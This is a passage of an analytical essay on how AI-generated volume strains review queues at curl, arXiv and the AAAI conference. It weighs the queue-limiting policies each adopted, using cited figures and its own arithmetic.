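His slides quote an example from Contrast Security. An AI scan of one large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would have cost about $128,000. That is $36 to review each finding, compared with nine cents to generate it (own arithmetic). Contrast Security sells security software and has an interest in such comparisons, but half an hour per finding is less than curl's maintainers say they need.

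By late May, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg was spending nearly all his working days on security reports, and his wife had become worried about his hours. The project therefore stopped accepting security reports from 1 July to 3 August, a break announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). The maintainers were delighted with the rest and caught up on other work. But the reports came back, and in October, during a period of ten reports a day, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, described spending most of a week sorting them.

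The clearest picture of what AI tools now send comes from a scan that curl had asked for. OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches important free software for flaws, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the verdicts:

| Verdict of the curl maintainers | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
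| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the scanner's findings, 91% were real bugs, including the 11% that were vulnerabilities (own arithmetic). Only about 43% of reports from other sources earlier in the year were ordinary bugs. The comparison slightly understates the scanner's performance because the project had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability. The stricter standard is also a way of limiting the queue, since reporters are less likely to get credit for trivial findings. Two weeks after the email, 11 of the bugs were still waiting for a fix, and Stenberg was considering leaving the program if later findings were equally minor.

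curl's rule on disclosing AI use has meanwhile lost its purpose as a filter. Every one of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months had involved AI, Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, wrote in October. A label that applies to every record has a J of zero, so it can't help anyone to choose between them. Stenberg's request that reporters explain the problem briefly in their own words seems more useful, because someone who doesn't understand the flaw will find that harder.

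### A cap on papers at arXiv

arXiv, a free server on which researchers post papers before peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions thus doubled in eight years and then doubled again in two. The last of these months also brought almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every 4.5 papers. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced a limit on submissions from 1 October and called it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

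IT之家's *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026) reports that arXiv now limits each person to two new papers a month and three under moderation at once. The article cites Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a small number of authors send many weak papers and delay good ones by days or weeks. A quota should work in that situation, but it would have removed none of September's papers if they had come from 20,200 people submitting no more than two each (own arithmetic). Large groups can also get round the limit because it applies to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns, as the astrophysicist behind the blog telescoper (2026) points out.

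arXiv had already tried to filter people by reputation. Since 21 January 2026, anyone posting for the first time has needed an endorsement from an established author in the field, whereas an email address from a university used to be enough, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Submissions still reached a record eight months later. They might have risen even more without the rule, but Boboris describes a sharp increase in submissions *per author*, and a hurdle for newcomers does nothing about people who are already inside.

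Another of arXiv's rules comes closer to what Spence's model requires, because it makes careless papers cost more than careful ones. An author whose paper contains clear proof of unchecked AI output, such as invented references, faces a one-year ban. After that, arXiv will take the author's papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them (Times Higher Education, *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*). If a ban costs a researcher the equivalent of $20,000 and moderators catch 5% of careless papers, it adds an expected $1,000 to the cost of a careless paper and almost nothing to the cost of a careful one (own arithmetic). The difficulty is catching that 5%, because somebody has to look for the evidence. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) quotes doubts that arXiv's staff can do so at this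 scale. Authors may also escape a ban by reading their papers once for leftover chatbot phrases and checking nothing else.

### More reviewers and an AI first review

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) mostly expanded its reviewing capacity instead of limiting submissions. Its 2026 conference received nearly 29,000 papers, about twice as many as the year before, and its reviewing committee tripled to 28,000 members, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). The number of papers per committee member fell from about 1.6 to one (own arithmetic). However, a committee can hardly triple in a year without taking on less experienced people, and the number of members doesn't measure how well they review.

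AAAI also gave all 22,977 papers that met its rules an AI review in addition to at least two human reviews. GPT-5 produced the AI reviews in several automated stages, finishing them all in less than a day. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews to human ones for technical accuracy and suggestions for improvement, but thought they overemphasized minor faults. About half of the committee members and chairs who responded said the AI had found problems that people would have missed, but only one in seven said it had changed their own evaluation.

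These opinions don't show whether AAAI accepted better papers, and they concern an extra review, not a gate that turns papers away. Verma's own experiment suggests caution about such a gate. Six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all the manuscripts, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds.

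All six models are now old, and nobody told them how many papers to accept. A lenient reviewer can still be useful if it ranks papers correctly, because the conference can set the cut-off itself. The acceptance rates don't show whether the models ranked the papers correctly. If a venue used such a model to screen submissions, authors could run the same model themselves and revise their papers until it accepted them, which would weaken the screening.

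### Whether to keep intake open

Stenberg rejects the advice to ignore AI-written reports, because a real flaw endangers curl's users however someone found it. In September, Anthropic's scanner found the first flaw in nearly three years that the maintainers rated high severity. Under unlikely conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The service that sent the most important report of the year later sent 45 mostly trivial findings, and a rule against AI-written reports would have excluded both.

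Rules based on reputation have a similar drawback. In late 2025, a young company named AISLE began reporting flaws in curl that its AI system had found. Its record was so good that Stenberg asked it for a full review in August 2026. AISLE (2026) says that 28 of the 29 findings it submitted that month were valid, and that it accounted for 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities fixed in curl's October release. These figures come from a press release, though it includes warm praise from Stenberg. A project that accepted reports only from established senders in 2025 might never have discovered how good AISLE's were. Individuals have fewer ways to become established than a company does. In an article by Socket, a maintainer named Piouffle says the project may have to accept reports only from verified researchers, and expects this to make it harder for junior researchers to enter the field.

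The argument for limiting submissions is that an overloaded queue already restricts access. When a few prolific authors delay everyone else's papers by weeks, capping their submissions improves access for the rest. If tired volunteers resign, the checks they would have done are also lost, and a later cap can't restore them.

The harm from refusing a submission depends on what happens afterward. If arXiv delays a paper, researchers can post it on a personal website or wait a month. A software flaw remains when maintainers refuse the report, and attackers can use the same AI tools to find it. Caps and pauses therefore seem easier to justify for papers than for reports of serious flaws. The curl project limits each contributor to two open proposals for code changes but has set no such limit on vulnerability reports.

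Since 26 October, curl has asked reporters to post flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Only more serious flaws stay private. Over 90% of recent submissions were not serious enough to stay private under this policy. The change doesn't reduce the work each report needs, and it gives attackers more time to exploit a minor flaw before users receive the fix. The maintainers accepted that risk because they could no longer do all the checking themselves.
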